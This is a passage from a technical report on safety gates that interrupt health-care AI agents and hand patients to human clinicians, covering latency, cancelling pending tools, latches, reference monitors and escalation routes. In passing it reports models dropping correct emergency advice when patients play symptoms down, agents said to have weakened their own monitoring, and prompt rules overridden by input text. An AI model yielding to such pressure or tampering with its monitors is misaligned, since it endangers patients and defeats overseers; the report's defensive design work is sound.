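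The company's own figures suggest that separate checks help. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, report an error rate in escalation to a human of 7.4% with the main model alone and 0.07% with the full set of supervisors. The comparison covers the whole system, so we cannot tell from it how much of the improvement came from where the checks run.

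A check after the conversation, like Sona's, can find cases that the live gate missed, but by then the man has closed the chat. An interruption needs a gate that examines the person's messages before or while the agent replies, and the three later checks usefully add to it.

### What the check costs in waiting time

Whether to run the check before the reply or alongside it depends largely on speed. Suppose the reply model takes 0.6 seconds to produce its first words and the gate takes 0.8 seconds to return a result.

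| Design | When the first words appear | Could unsafe words appear before the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Gate first, then reply | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 s | No |
| Gate and reply in parallel, reply held back | The later of 0.8 and 0.6 = 0.8 s | No |
| Gate and reply in parallel, no hold | 0.6 s | Yes, for 0.2 s |

In this example, holding the reply is 0.6 seconds faster than running the gate first and adds only 0.2 seconds compared with no hold. Without the hold, the person would see just a few words before the verdict. But response times vary. If the gate took four seconds, the person could read a whole cheerful paragraph about pharmacies before the system reacted, whereas with the hold they would only wait longer for a reply. The hold also needs a time limit, after which the orchestrator treats the missing verdict as an alarm.

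Running the gate first is the better default for a text agent with a reasonably fast gate. In a text chat, 1.4 seconds is hardly noticeable. CareConnect's median response takes 2.2 seconds, and ECHO takes up to three seconds to show its first words. Running the gate first is also simpler, because an alarm leaves no draft to discard or tool request to cancel.

Voice agents have much less time. Mukherjee and colleagues aim for the agent to start speaking within about a second of the caller finishing. Detecting the end of the caller's speech and transcribing it takes 150 to 300 milliseconds, the language model's first words take about 500, and turning them into speech takes another 100 to 200. The total is 750 to 1,000 milliseconds, which leaves at most 250 milliseconds for a gate that runs first.

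A 0.8-second gate would not fit into that gap, but it could run in parallel with the model. It would start once the transcript was ready and return its result 0.3 seconds after the model's first words. Meanwhile, the system could convert those words to speech but hold the audio until the result arrived. The caller would wait 0.1 to 0.2 seconds longer than without a gate.

A parallel design has to hold back tool calls as well as replies. If the reply model can call a tool after 0.3 seconds, it can change the man's pharmacy half a second before the gate reports a problem. He would never see the reply, but the change would already have happened.

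### Cleaning up unfinished work

When the gate fires, the orchestrator should record that the conversation has been interrupted before it starts cleaning up. Otherwise the old phase can keep acting during the cleanup.

The man might send two messages, one mentioning his chest and another, half a second later, asking whether the pharmacy opens on Saturdays. With the timings above, the gate raises the alarm over the first message at 0.8 seconds. At 1.3 seconds it clears the second, which is harmless on its own, and a reply about opening hours is ready to send. A "safe" verdict on a later message must never cancel an earlier alarm, so the orchestrator has to block that reply by checking for a recorded interruption immediately before it sends any message or runs any tool.

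If an interruption comes while the agent is writing a reply, the orchestrator discards whatever the patient has not yet seen. If part of the reply has already appeared, the conversation history should contain only that part. Otherwise, when the conversation resumes, the model will treat the full draft as already sent to the patient. The event record should keep the discarded text so that a reviewer can see what the agent was about to send.

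**Pending tool calls.** BPMN separates work in progress, which the engine cancels, from finished work, which it has to reverse with a further action. In the standard's travel example, if one booking fails, a handler cancels the flight or hotel the customer has already booked. In the refill case, a search for nearby pharmacies is still in progress, so the orchestrator can cancel it. The order for tablets has already reached the doctor's queue, but cancelling the conversation does not remove it.

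*enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a security framework for AI assistants in general, voids a queued request if an operator stops the agent while it is waiting for a human's approval. A later click on "approve" then has no effect. In the refill case, this would prevent the doctor from approving the order two hours later without seeing the line about the man's chest. The order should stay on file, though, because he still needs his tablets and the nurse can decide what to do about them.

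When the agent takes a reversible action, Metere's framework also stores a way to undo it. The store has limited space, and once it fills up, the oldest actions become permanent. Some actions can't be undone at all. If the agent has already sent the prescription to a pharmacy, someone has to send a second message asking the pharmacist to wait.

Teams should specify what happens to each tool's work after an interruption rather than leave it to the workflow engine. If a designer specifies no handler for an error, BPMN by default reverses every completed activity in that part of the process. In a health agent, that could delete the record of symptoms the patient has just reported. OMG's *BPMN 2.1 RTF Avatar*, a later issue log, contains a complaint that the standard is vague about what triggers a cancellation.

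A network failure may also leave the orchestrator unable to tell whether an action, such as placing an order, went through, and trying again may repeat it. *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents* (Hall, 2026), a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, recommends giving each action a unique key so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore a duplicate.

Many chat services use a timer to close a session after several minutes of silence. A man with chest tightness may go quiet because he is phoning an ambulance or has collapsed, so the interruption must cancel that timer. It should also suspend automatic messages, such as a request to rate the service. The escalation path then starts its own timers, for instance to contact someone else if the nurse doesn't answer.

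**The saved phase.** The orchestrator records which phase it left and which question was still open. Harel's statecharts include a "history" entry for this purpose. The simple form returns to the last phase, and the deep form returns to the exact step within it. In Harel's main example, a digital wristwatch, the display automatically returns to its previous setting when an alarm stops beeping. A health agent should store the same information but must not return automatically, since only a release can restart the normal conversation.

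Some systems also need a separate way to save the message that caused the interruption. ECHO adds each exchange to its long-term memory after it finishes sending the reply. If a gate blocks the message and the model never replies, a design like this could lose the most important thing the user said. The orchestrator should save the message when the gate fires.

People keep typing while the system switches over. Their messages should go to the escalation path, where a human can read them, and never into a queue for the old phase. This is easy to get wrong in voice calls. In the transfer procedure Hall describes, the agent asks the caller to hold and can't be interrupted while it does. The software then disables the caller's audio and plays music while it briefs a supervisor.

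Letting the sentence finish makes sense, because the caller needs to know what is happening. Disabling the audio is reasonable for a billing dispute, which is the kind of call Hall has in mind. In a medical call, though, it means nobody hears the caller say she can't breathe. A health agent should keep listening and running the gate until a human joins the call.

### Stopping at once or at the next checkpoint

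An orchestrator can halt the agent's work immediately or let it continue to the next safe stopping point. Metere chose the second method because a forced stop can leave shared data half changed. In the refill case, the agent might have cancelled the old pharmacy without yet entering the new one. Under Metere's method, the agent's code pauses at checkpoints between actions and goes no further if an operator has stopped the session.

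Checkpoints delay the interruption, because the agent keeps working until it reaches the next one. A turn in ECHO takes between 4.8 and 8.8 seconds on average, depending on the model, so if the only checkpoint came at the end of a turn, the agent could keep working for nearly nine seconds after the alarm. CareConnect lets its model alternate between reasoning and tool use up to ten times for a single message, so it also needs a checkpoint between rounds. A checkpoint has no effect if the code never reaches it, for example because an outside system has stopped responding.

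The two methods suit different parts of the work. The orchestrator can stop a reply at once, because cutting off unseen text damages no data. A database change should finish or be reversed before the agent stops. If the change takes longer than a set limit, the orchestrator should force it to stop and flag the record for a person to check. None of this should delay escalation, which can start while the old work is still stopping.

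### How the routing failed in the Kenyan coaching agent

An interruption can fail even when the model responds well, as happened with the Kenyan coaching agent. Mittal and colleagues found several test conversations in which the model appeared to have reversed a correct escalation. Rewriting the model's instructions did not fix these failures, which the team traced to the routing layer, the part of the system that turns the model's output into actions such as ending a session or alerting a clinician.

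One fault was that the action for closing a session fired whenever the user sent an acknowledgement such as "thanks" or "sawa" (Swahili for "OK"). In one test, the agent escalated a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, and the session ended when the user replied politely. The developers changed the rule so that the session cannot close while a serious concern is unresolved.

Harel's statechart notation can attach a condition to a transition, so that an event moves the system to a new state only if the condition is true at that moment. Every exit from a health conversation needs such a condition, including the inactivity timer and the user's own "end chat" button. If the user does leave, the escalation has to continue without them.

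Another fault came from keeping the trigger list in two places. The model's instructions classed certain symptoms in pregnancy as emergencies, but the routing layer had its own criteria for each action, and over time these had come to differ from the instructions. The criteria for the emergency action included no signs related to pregnancy or the weeks after birth, while those for a milder action, requesting a clinician's review, included "concerning but non-urgent" pregnancy symptoms. As a result, some emergencies were sent for review instead of triggering the emergency action.

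The developers made the two sets of criteria match again and ruled out the milder action for the most dangerous signs. This ended a type of under-escalation that changing the instructions had not affected. A single trigger list used by both components would prevent the problem from recurring.

The clinician-review action also needed rebuilding because it sent users back to the main menu. It now saves the concern in the user's profile, notifies the clinical team and places the conversation in a queue for a human operator. The user's next message goes to the same queue.

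A fourth fault affected the tests. The agent stored its memory by WhatsApp contact, and the team ran every simulated user from the same number. The agent once addressed a farmer as a new mother because the previous simulated user had been one. The team fixed this by limiting memory to one session. Any gate that uses saved history could make a similar mistake when two people share a phone.

These faults are hard to find by reading conversations. In one round of testing, a routing error prevented the version built on MedGemma, Google's medical model, from triggering any escalation action. Mittal and colleagues point out that in a transcript, such a failure looks the same as poor judgement by the model. The log has to include every action the routing layer took, so a team can tell whether to fix the model or the software around it. At the time of writing, Mittal and colleagues were also adding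 fixed rules, independent of the model, for the most dangerous signs.

### The chest-tightness case from message to interruption

In the refill case, suppose the clinic has put all five phases inside one outer state and runs the gate in parallel with the reply, holding the reply back. The gate combines phrase rules with a language model. The times are illustrative and count from when the man presses send.

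1. **0 seconds.** His message about the pharmacy and his tight chest arrives during wrap-up. The orchestrator sends it to the reply model and to the gate. The gate also receives the saved state, which includes his high blood pressure.
2. **0.001 seconds.** The phrase rules find nothing. They look for "chest pain", and he wrote that his chest felt tight.
3. **0.3 seconds.** The reply model requests the tool that changes the pharmacy. The orchestrator holds the request.
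4. **0.6 seconds.** The first words of a helpful reply about pharmacies are ready. The orchestrator holds those too.
5. **0.8 seconds.** The gate's language model reports new chest tightness. That trigger calls for a full stop, even though he blamed moving furniture.
6. **Immediately afterwards.** The orchestrator records the interruption, along with the message, the trigger and the phase. It leaves the normal conversation and starts the escalation path, which alerts the nurse.
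7. **0.9 seconds.** The man sees a message that the clinic's doctors wrote in advance. It tells him that chest tightness needs urgent attention, gives the emergency number and explains that the clinic is contacting a nurse.
8. **Over the next second.** The orchestrator discards the draft reply and the pharmacy request. It suspends the order in the doctor's queue, so that nobody can approve it by mistake, and cancels the inactivity timer.
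9. **15 seconds.** He writes that it's honestly fine and asks whether the pharmacy on the high street opens on Saturdays. The orchestrator adds his message to the conversation that the nurse is about to open, and the agent does not answer it.

If he had mentioned his chest while choosing a pharmacy, a phase the clinic added later, the same steps would have followed. Only the phase in the event record would have been different.

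## What authority the safety gate needs over the agent

A safety gate needs authority over the agent as well as accuracy. In the refill case, the gate's alarm took effect because the orchestrator held the reply, blocked the pharmacy change and alerted the nurse. If the clinic had connected the same gate only to a log file, the alarm would still have been correct, but nobody would have acted on it and the man would have received his answer about the pharmacy.

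### Six powers

The gate needs access to every message and action, and the authority to withhold a reply, halt tools, take over the channel, summon a human, and stay in the alarm state once triggered. In most systems the orchestrator carries out these interventions, but it must do so whenever the gate returns an alarm.

The gate needs access to the whole conversation, including voice notes, photos and forms, because it cannot detect danger in anything it does not receive. It also has to keep checking after a task has started, because a task that starts safely can become unsafe, as the refill conversation did. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated robots whose circumstances changed while they worked. Systems that checked each action beforehand filtered out forbidden actions about as well as the team's own system, but they could not detect an action that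 became unsafe midway. With monitoring during the task, the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 100% to 22%.

If the gate cannot hold a reply, the person may read it before the alarm arrives. Holding also gives the gate time to decide. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for AI agents, explains that a monitor that can only allow or refuse an action must decide as soon as the agent proposes it, while one that can hold the action can wait for better evidence, such as the result of a slower second check. *Kairos* adds that the system must tell the agent when it refuses a held action. Otherwise, after the nurse lets the conversation resume, the agent might tell the man that his tablets are waiting at the new pharmacy, even though the orchestrator discarded the pharmacy request.

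A gate that controls only text can display a crisis message while the agent's tools keep running. In the coaching case, the app might already have scheduled a cheerful notification for next month that asks the woman how her three things went.

Taking over the channel means that the escalation path, not the agent, controls what the person sees next. *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots, shows how this differs from blocking. Only one of its three gates can end a task. The other two can block an action, after which the robot's planner picks a safer one or stops. Blocking works if the robot has a safer way to do the job. But if a gate only blocks a health agent's reply about pharmacies, the agent may write a better reply on the same topic and would still control what the person sees.

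A system that can stop the agent but cannot alert a human leaves the person with a frozen chat. The system must be able to send this alert without relying on the agent. Staff and patients also need a way to start an interruption by hand. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, gives buyers a test of whether a patient or clinician can stop the agent's output from taking clinical effect until a human has reviewed it. By this test, a system that doesn't allow this is unfit for use, however well it performs.

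The latch protects all the other powers from the next harmless message, such as the man's assurance that the tightness has gone.

### Which component wins a disagreement

These powers are of little use if another component can cancel them, so a stop from the gate always takes precedence over any component's approval.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, sets out the same rule for software that rewrites its own instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts. One language model proposes a change and another grades it. The system applies the change only if the grading model approves it and it passes a set of fixed checks, so the grading model's approval cannot override a failed check.

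A health agent needs one more term, for the latch:

- *A* is 1 if the action has every other approval it needs.
- *G* is 1 if the gate has returned "safe" for the current message, and 0 if it has raised an alarm or returned nothing.
- *L* is 1 if a latch is in force.

The orchestrator may send a reply or run a tool only if *A* × *G* × (1 − *L*) = 1. If a doctor working through the clinic's queue approves the man's order, *A* becomes 1, but *L* is also 1, so the product is 0 and the order does not go through. The doctor may have the authority to release the latch, but must decide to do so separately, after seeing why it was set.

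Any component can raise an alarm, but no software component can cancel one. If the agent requests a nurse, the request goes through even if the gate has found nothing.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes a two-stage gate in which a slower reasoning step can dismiss a flag from the first classifier. This is consistent with the rule above because both stages belong to the gate, and there is no stop to override until the whole gate has returned its verdict. But the team should choose a few phrase rules that stop the agent without second-stage review, such as one that matches "I've taken all my pills". A rule that detects a numb arm by searching for the letters "numb" and "arm" would be a poor choice, because it also matches "pharmacy, lot number".

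Other designs let the agent override the check. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that reviews an agent's request before it changes any data. If the gate flags a problem, the agent can correct the request, ask the user, or resubmit the request unchanged if it still appears correct. Allowing resubmission is reasonable for everyday errors, since the gate may be wrong. In an emergency, however, it would let the agent override a warning about a danger the agent had missed.

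### The reference monitor

Computer security calls a component with this kind of authority a *reference monitor*. A panel recommended one in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which looked at computers shared by people with different security clearances. Any of these users might be malicious, so keeping outsiders away was not enough. The reference monitor checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data or another program against a list of what that user may do. The system must always invoke it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

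**The agent must have no way to bypass the safety gate.** Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, places checks at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the log. That architecture covers what an agent does but not what it says. In a health conversation, a reply can do as much harm as a database change, so sending a reply must count as an action that the gate checks.

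Safety gates often have gaps in practice. Amigo sells a platform for building agents, including clinical ones. Its documentation page *Runtime Safety* says the platform can pause an agent's tool call until a person approves it. The page states that this works in text conversations, but not in voice calls or for tools that the agent's companion skills call. A clinic that tested only text conversations might not notice that its phone line lacks this protection.

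*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes closing such gaps by having the outside systems reject any change that lacks the checking component's credentials. If the refill clinic's pharmacy system worked this way, an unchecked change from a code path that somebody had forgotten to guard would produce an error and not go through.

The safety gate needs to be protected from tampering, so a rule in the agent's prompt is not enough. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security analysis of AI agents that includes experiments on three coding tools, explains that such a rule reaches the model in the same input as the text it is meant to control. That text can override the rule, however carefully it is worded. Patients are rarely attackers, but a patient who keeps insisting that everything is fine can have a similar effect.

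The agent itself could also tamper with the gate. In August, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) described how OpenAI's agents had interfered with company systems, and in October the company reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring. A health agent's gate should therefore run under a separate account, and the agent must have no permission to change the gate's code, trigger list, thresholds or records.

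*Ring-0 by Default* points out that a language model used as a monitor still reads text that the agent controls. Suppose the refill agent updates its saved summary to "chest discomfort after lifting furniture, no concerns". A gate that reads only the summary would treat the agent's interpretation as fact. The gate should always receive the person's own words, with the summary as a supplement.

**Small enough to verify.** The 1972 study mentions that expert teams had succeeded in every known attempt to break into computer systems. The panel noted that even a failed attempt would not have shown that a system had no flaws left. To be confident in a component, people must be able to analyse it, so it has to be small enough for them to do so.

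No language model is small enough to examine completely, so the gate needs two parts. The detector can be large, and the team can only estimate its error rate from samples. The enforcement part, which checks for a recorded interruption before every reply and tool call, can be ordinary code short enough for an engineer to examine completely. *Agenra* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, goes further, with an enforcement core whose properties its developers proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The core can guarantee that an approval exists before a tool runs, but not that the reviewer was right to give it. Similarly, a verified health gate could guarantee that the agent sends nothing after an alarm, but it would still depend on the detector to raise the alarm.

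### How models do when the decision is theirs

It would be simpler to let the agent decide when to escalate. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this is unsafe, for different reasons.

Zheng and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on 400 invented episodes of healthcare work. They wrote 40 scenarios, such as a nurse-line call about chest pain, and made two copies of each with different details. Each copy had five versions: complete, missing a key fact, with an outdated summary, with a contradiction, and with a danger sign that arrives after the request. The contradictions included patients who played down worrying objective findings. The team used 80 episodes for tuning and 320 for testing, and 100 of the test episodes required escalation.

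The models did much better on tidy cases than on messy ones. The strongest was right in 97% of complete episodes but only 78% of those with a contradiction, and another was right in 91% and 12%. Several models treated a 58-year-old smoker's chest tightness on exertion, a classic sign of unstable angina, as a routine scheduling matter. The smallest model, writing up a visit after which the patient had disclosed active suicidal thoughts, drafted a note that the patient had improved, with a stated confidence of 90%. In many other cases, the model identified the danger in its explanation but then asked a question or declined.

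The score based on warning signs, mentioned earlier, belongs to a controller that can override the model:

R = w_u × (1 − confidence) + w_c × C + w_m × M + w_h × H

*C*, *M* and *H* are each 1 if phrase rules find a contradiction, missing information or a high-risk symptom, respectively, and the *w* terms are weights. If *R* reaches an upper threshold, the controller escalates regardless of the model's choice. If *R* is between a lower threshold and the upper one, the controller turns an answer into a question. It never downgrades an escalation, so it follows the precedence rule.

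The table shows the models' results when they were prompted to look for risk. The false alarm counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Missed escalations, model alone (of 100) | Missed, with controller | False alarms, model alone (of 220) | False alarms, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97 | 16 | 0 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90 | 16 | 0 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48 | 12 | 3 | 37 |
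| Qwen3-4B | 46 | 16 | 4 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 24 | 4 | 16 |

The weakest models gained most from the controller, and the strongest gained eight escalations for twelve extra false alarms.

These figures are weak evidence about real clinics. One author wrote all the correct answers and no clinician checked them. The 400 episodes are variations on only 40 scenarios, and all five models are small. When Zheng and colleagues counted only episodes with a single acceptable action, the strongest model's gain disappeared. The controller also relied on the brittle phrase rules described earlier, whose recall fell from 1.00 to 0.00 on reworded phrases. A detector that compared meanings recovered nine of the ten reworded danger signs, but that test included no harmless phrases, so its false alarm rate is unknown. The benchmark shows that small models should not make the final decision on escalation,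 and that a controller that overrides them is limited by the accuracy of its detector.

The leading models in Mittal and colleagues' simulations had a different weakness. They usually recognised the emergency at first and gave the right advice, but they dropped that advice when the simulated user played the symptoms down without adding any new medical facts. This happened with ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma.

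A woman who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the agent told her to get emergency care. When she replied that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, the agent agreed that this could be normal. Another woman was bleeding at 18 weeks. When she suggested that sex had caused it and said it had stopped, the agent told her that light spotting was usually not a problem, and the conversation ended. In its first tests, the Kenyan agent maintained the escalation in only two of nine such scenarios.

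Real patients have many reasons to talk like this, including fear, the cost of care and losing a day's pay. User feedback is unlikely to expose the problem. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people rated agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy, so a patient may give the agent a high score just after it has reassured them.

After the developers rewrote the agents' instructions and repaired the routing faults described earlier, both versions of the Kenyan agent kept to their advice in every scenario of this kind. The woman who was bleeding now tried six arguments in a row: it was a tiny amount, it had stopped, she might waste the hospital's time, she had no pain, her partner was at work, and the internet said spotting was common. The agent told her to go to hospital each time.

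Better instructions can clearly help, but there are reasons for caution. The developers had revised the agents in response to failures in the same series of tests. One instance of a language model played the users and another judged the conversations, and in Kenya and South Africa a single clinician set the correct level of urgency. The memory fault that mixed up simulated users affected the early Kenyan rounds, so the starting figure of two in nine is rough. The simulations do not show how often real patients argue this way. Mittal and colleagues advise developers to repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes.

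A latch would help here even if the model remained easy to persuade, because in these conversations the agent had already recognised the emergency. If its first escalation had triggered an interruption, the user's later arguments could have changed what the model wrote, but not whether a human became involved.

### Hard stop, injected protocol or a stronger model

There are three main proposals for what should happen once a system detects danger.

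The refill case uses a *hard stop*, in which the agent stops replying and the user sees a fixed message instead. Doctors have approved every word of the message, and the user cannot argue with the model. But in the coaching case, the woman has just hinted at suicide, perhaps for the first time, and a sudden block of standard text might make her close the app. Every false alarm carries the same risk with someone who was never in danger.

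*Protocol injection* is meant to avoid this by leaving the agent in the conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes a system developed by the company Sword Health. When an alarm is confirmed, the system adds instructions to the input of the model already talking to the person. They tell the model to acknowledge what the person has said, ask for clarification if the risk is unclear, and offer suitable crisis resources. The instructions stay in place while the risk continues, and the same model writes every reply.

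Sword Health's team tested this with simulated patients based on real Reddit posts. Each conversation ran normally until the first confirmed alarm and then split in two, one branch with the safety layer and one without. Five licensed psychologists, who did not know about the comparison, rated the replies. With the safety layer, the estimated share of proper escalations rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The margins of error are wide (GPT-5-chat's gain could be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points), but both models improved. The psychologists saw no clear increase in excessive responses or loss of rapport.

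This is good evidence that injected instructions improve what a model writes, but weaker evidence that they get people to safety. No human was there to receive the escalations, and the team did not study how false alarms affected safe conversations. The layer first detected risk at the same turn as the psychologists in 55% of the risky conversations, later in 35%, and never in 8%. A hard stop with the same detector would have had the same delays and misses, but it would not have depended on the model following its instructions. With injection, about one in nine escalations still fell short.

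The study compared injection only with doing nothing, so choosing between injection and a hard stop is partly a matter of judgement. Injection seems well suited to the lower tier, where the agent asks a question and the conversation continues. A hard stop is safer for a full-stop trigger. A team could still use an injected protocol to make the conversation more humane while the person waits, provided that the tool block, the alert and the latch all work without the model.

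The third proposal is to rely on a stronger model's judgement, and some evidence supports it. The largest model in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark missed a third as many escalations as the smallest, and GPT-5-chat did more than twice as well as Qwen3.5-27B without any safety layer. GPT-5-chat and the benchmark's models are all well behind the best models of late 2026.

Training can also improve the decision directly. In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions about loans, hotel bookings, toxic comments and films. Each prompt included a hint and stated its accuracy. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. When GPT-5-mini was allowed to reason for longer and was told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. A version of Qwen3.5-9B that the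 team had trained to weigh errors against escalations made almost no mistakes, even on the film data, which was not part of its training.

But patients do not tell the agent how accurate its assessment is likely to be, and without that figure the trained model's score fell to about 84%. The study also found that larger models were not consistently more cautious. GPT-5-nano handed over half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 91%, while the larger GPT-5-mini did so only when it was about 53%. A clinic that upgraded from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini might not notice that its agent had become much less cautious.

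A stronger model will make fewer mistakes for the gate to catch, but it does not replace the gate. If one model both writes the reply and judges the danger, a single misreading can cause both to go wrong. For example, a model that accepts the man's explanation about the furniture will probably write about pharmacies and see no reason to call a nurse. A separate gate gives the system a second chance to recognize the danger, particularly if it uses a different model.

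Some products have a separate monitor that only records. On Amigo's voice calls, an evaluator compares each draft reply with the agent's rules and stores a verdict that does not change the call. According to the documentation, no independent subsystem can make up for missing escalation instructions, and customers should not assume that the platform will page a clinician. Human operators can take over a call if they are listening to it. *Copewell*, by contrast, describes a supervisor agent that can override the system's routing or step into a conversation.

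It is sensible for a team to try out a new gate by having it record without acting, so they can count false alarms before they disturb anyone. After the trial, the gate needs the authority to interrupt the agent, because otherwise it will only record emergencies that it could have stopped.

### What the gate should not do

A gate needs broad power to stop actions but very little power to start them. For instance, it may suspend the man's order but should not delete it or change the dose.

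The gate should not diagnose either. It has detected a sign, and chest tightness has many causes, some of them harmless. The fixed message can tell the man that the symptom needs urgent attention, but should not say that he is having a heart attack. The opposite mistake, which is easier to overlook, is to reassure the user when the gate finds nothing. The agent must not do this, because someone can be unwell without triggering the gate.

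The gate also should not call the police by itself. The number of false alarms is reason enough, whatever the law requires for human oversight. In the earlier example, only 100 of the 747 alarms were real. An automatic call for each would send officers to the homes of 647 people who were not in that kind of crisis. Some of them might never confide in such a service again. A human can first ask the person what is happening and where they are.

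The hardest case is someone who reports an overdose and then stops replying while no member of staff answers. Waiting could be fatal. The team should decide in advance, with clinicians, who calls an ambulance and on what information. That decision belongs in the escalation path rather than the detector's settings, so that people can review it.

### When the gate itself breaks

A gate can crash, time out or return something unreadable. If the system *fails open*, the agent carries on as though the gate had found no problem. The patient sees no difference, and the clinic may not notice for days. Tallam's architecture instead *fails closed*, which means an action goes ahead only if every relevant check has explicitly allowed it.

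Systems often fail open by accident. Wahi describes an AI judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5. An automatic optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge began returning text without scores. The surrounding software could not read this text, so it silently filled in a 3 every time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken version. A health gate could fail in the same way if its software treated unreadable output as "safe" by default instead of raising an alarm.

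Failing closed has drawbacks too. Patients lose a service they may depend on, and alerts can overwhelm the staff. Suppose a clinic's agent receives 3,000 messages an hour and the gate goes down for ten minutes. If every missing verdict counted as an alarm, the nurse would get 500 alerts, and a real emergency could be anywhere among them.

A better plan still treats a single missing verdict as an alarm, but treats several messages in a row without a verdict as an outage. In an outage, the orchestrator puts the whole service into a restricted mode and alerts the staff once. Patients see a notice with the emergency number and a way to reach the clinic. The agent writes no replies, although simple phrase rules can keep running and send any obvious emergency to the nurse. The clinic can still offer tasks that work entirely through buttons, such as checking an appointment time, because patients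 cannot type a symptom there that the system would miss.

None of this helps if the gate appears to be working but returns "safe" for everything. To catch that, the orchestrator can send the gate an invented emergency every few minutes, marked so that no nurse receives an alert. If the gate returns "safe", the service goes into restricted mode.

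## Getting the person to a human

Once the gate has stopped the agent, somebody still has to help the person, and little published work explains how to arrange that. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (Bailo, Carsana and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 publications on chatbots, screening models and other AI tools for survivors. Many mention escalation to a human, but none describes it as a step that a team could test, with defined triggers, time limits, a fallback and a procedure for failures. The review left out hotlines' own manuals, which may contain such procedures. *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes clear escalation paths among the safeguards that a group of industry and academic experts agreed on. For the details, a builder has to look at the few services that have tried handing people over to a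 human.

### Six routes

An escalation path can use any of six routes, and often needs several at once.

| Route | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed crisis or emergency number | Always, as the minimum | The person has to make the call |
| Warm handoff | A trained human is on duty and the person is still in the conversation | Needs staff at all hours |
| Clinician's call back | The person has left, or staff cannot join the conversation | Many people do not answer |
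| Alert to the treating clinician | The person is in care and the danger is not immediate | The clinician may be asleep or with a patient |
| Contact chosen by the person | Extra support from a friend or relative would help | The contact has no training and may be unavailable |
| Emergency services | Someone may die or be badly hurt soon | Responders need a location, and a false alarm can do harm |

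A displayed phone number takes almost no effort to provide and appears at once, so every interruption should include one, but it is weak on its own. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites an interview study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, a crisis service, and one interview study cannot show how most people behave. The finding is still a good reason not to count a displayed number as a completed handoff.

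The number also has to be correct. In a test of 29 chatbots that Zuromski and colleagues cite, most offered emergency contacts but often got the details wrong. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The software should therefore insert a number that staff have checked for the person's country, rather than rely on the language model to provide one.

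In a warm handoff, nobody has to find the person again. Supportiv, an American service for anonymous group chats, has a trained moderator in every chat. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) covers 169,181 of its chats from 2024. About 71 seconds after the AI flagged a message, the moderator followed up and asked whether the user wanted to kill themselves right now. If the user said yes or could not confirm that they were safe, the screen switched to a list of live crisis services that the user could reach in one click.

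Moderators referred 5,472 users in this way, but this figure doesn't show how many of them spoke with a crisis service. All the authors are current or former Supportiv employees. Supportiv collects no identifying information, so nobody can call back a user who closes the chat.

Many people who trigger an alert already have a clinician. In Glasner and colleagues' study of Sona, the wellbeing chatbot whose crisis classifier appeared earlier, 18 of the 25 people its clinicians managed to reach in one phase were already receiving mental health care, as were 44 of 73 in the next. The researchers suggest that involving the person's existing clinician, when it is safe to do so, may be better than calling emergency services because it avoids fragmenting the person's care and is less likely to damage trust. Grow Therapy's coach already notifies the client's therapist. If the danger may be immediate,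 though, an alert to the clinician should go out alongside a faster route to help.

Emergency services are appropriate in the refill case. The man should call an ambulance himself if he can, because the dispatcher will ask about his symptoms and location. The nurse can stay in touch with him during the call. If he can't call, the nurse has to call for him and needs his current location, which may not be the address on file.

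### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

The best-known system for alerting a friend or relative is Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree it may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app notification.

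The message gives only the general reason and asks the contact to check in. It includes nothing from the chat. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

The human review is the best part of this design because a false alarm to a friend reveals something private that the user cannot take back, while one to a clinician wastes some time. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review only after the user has been told about the possible alert.

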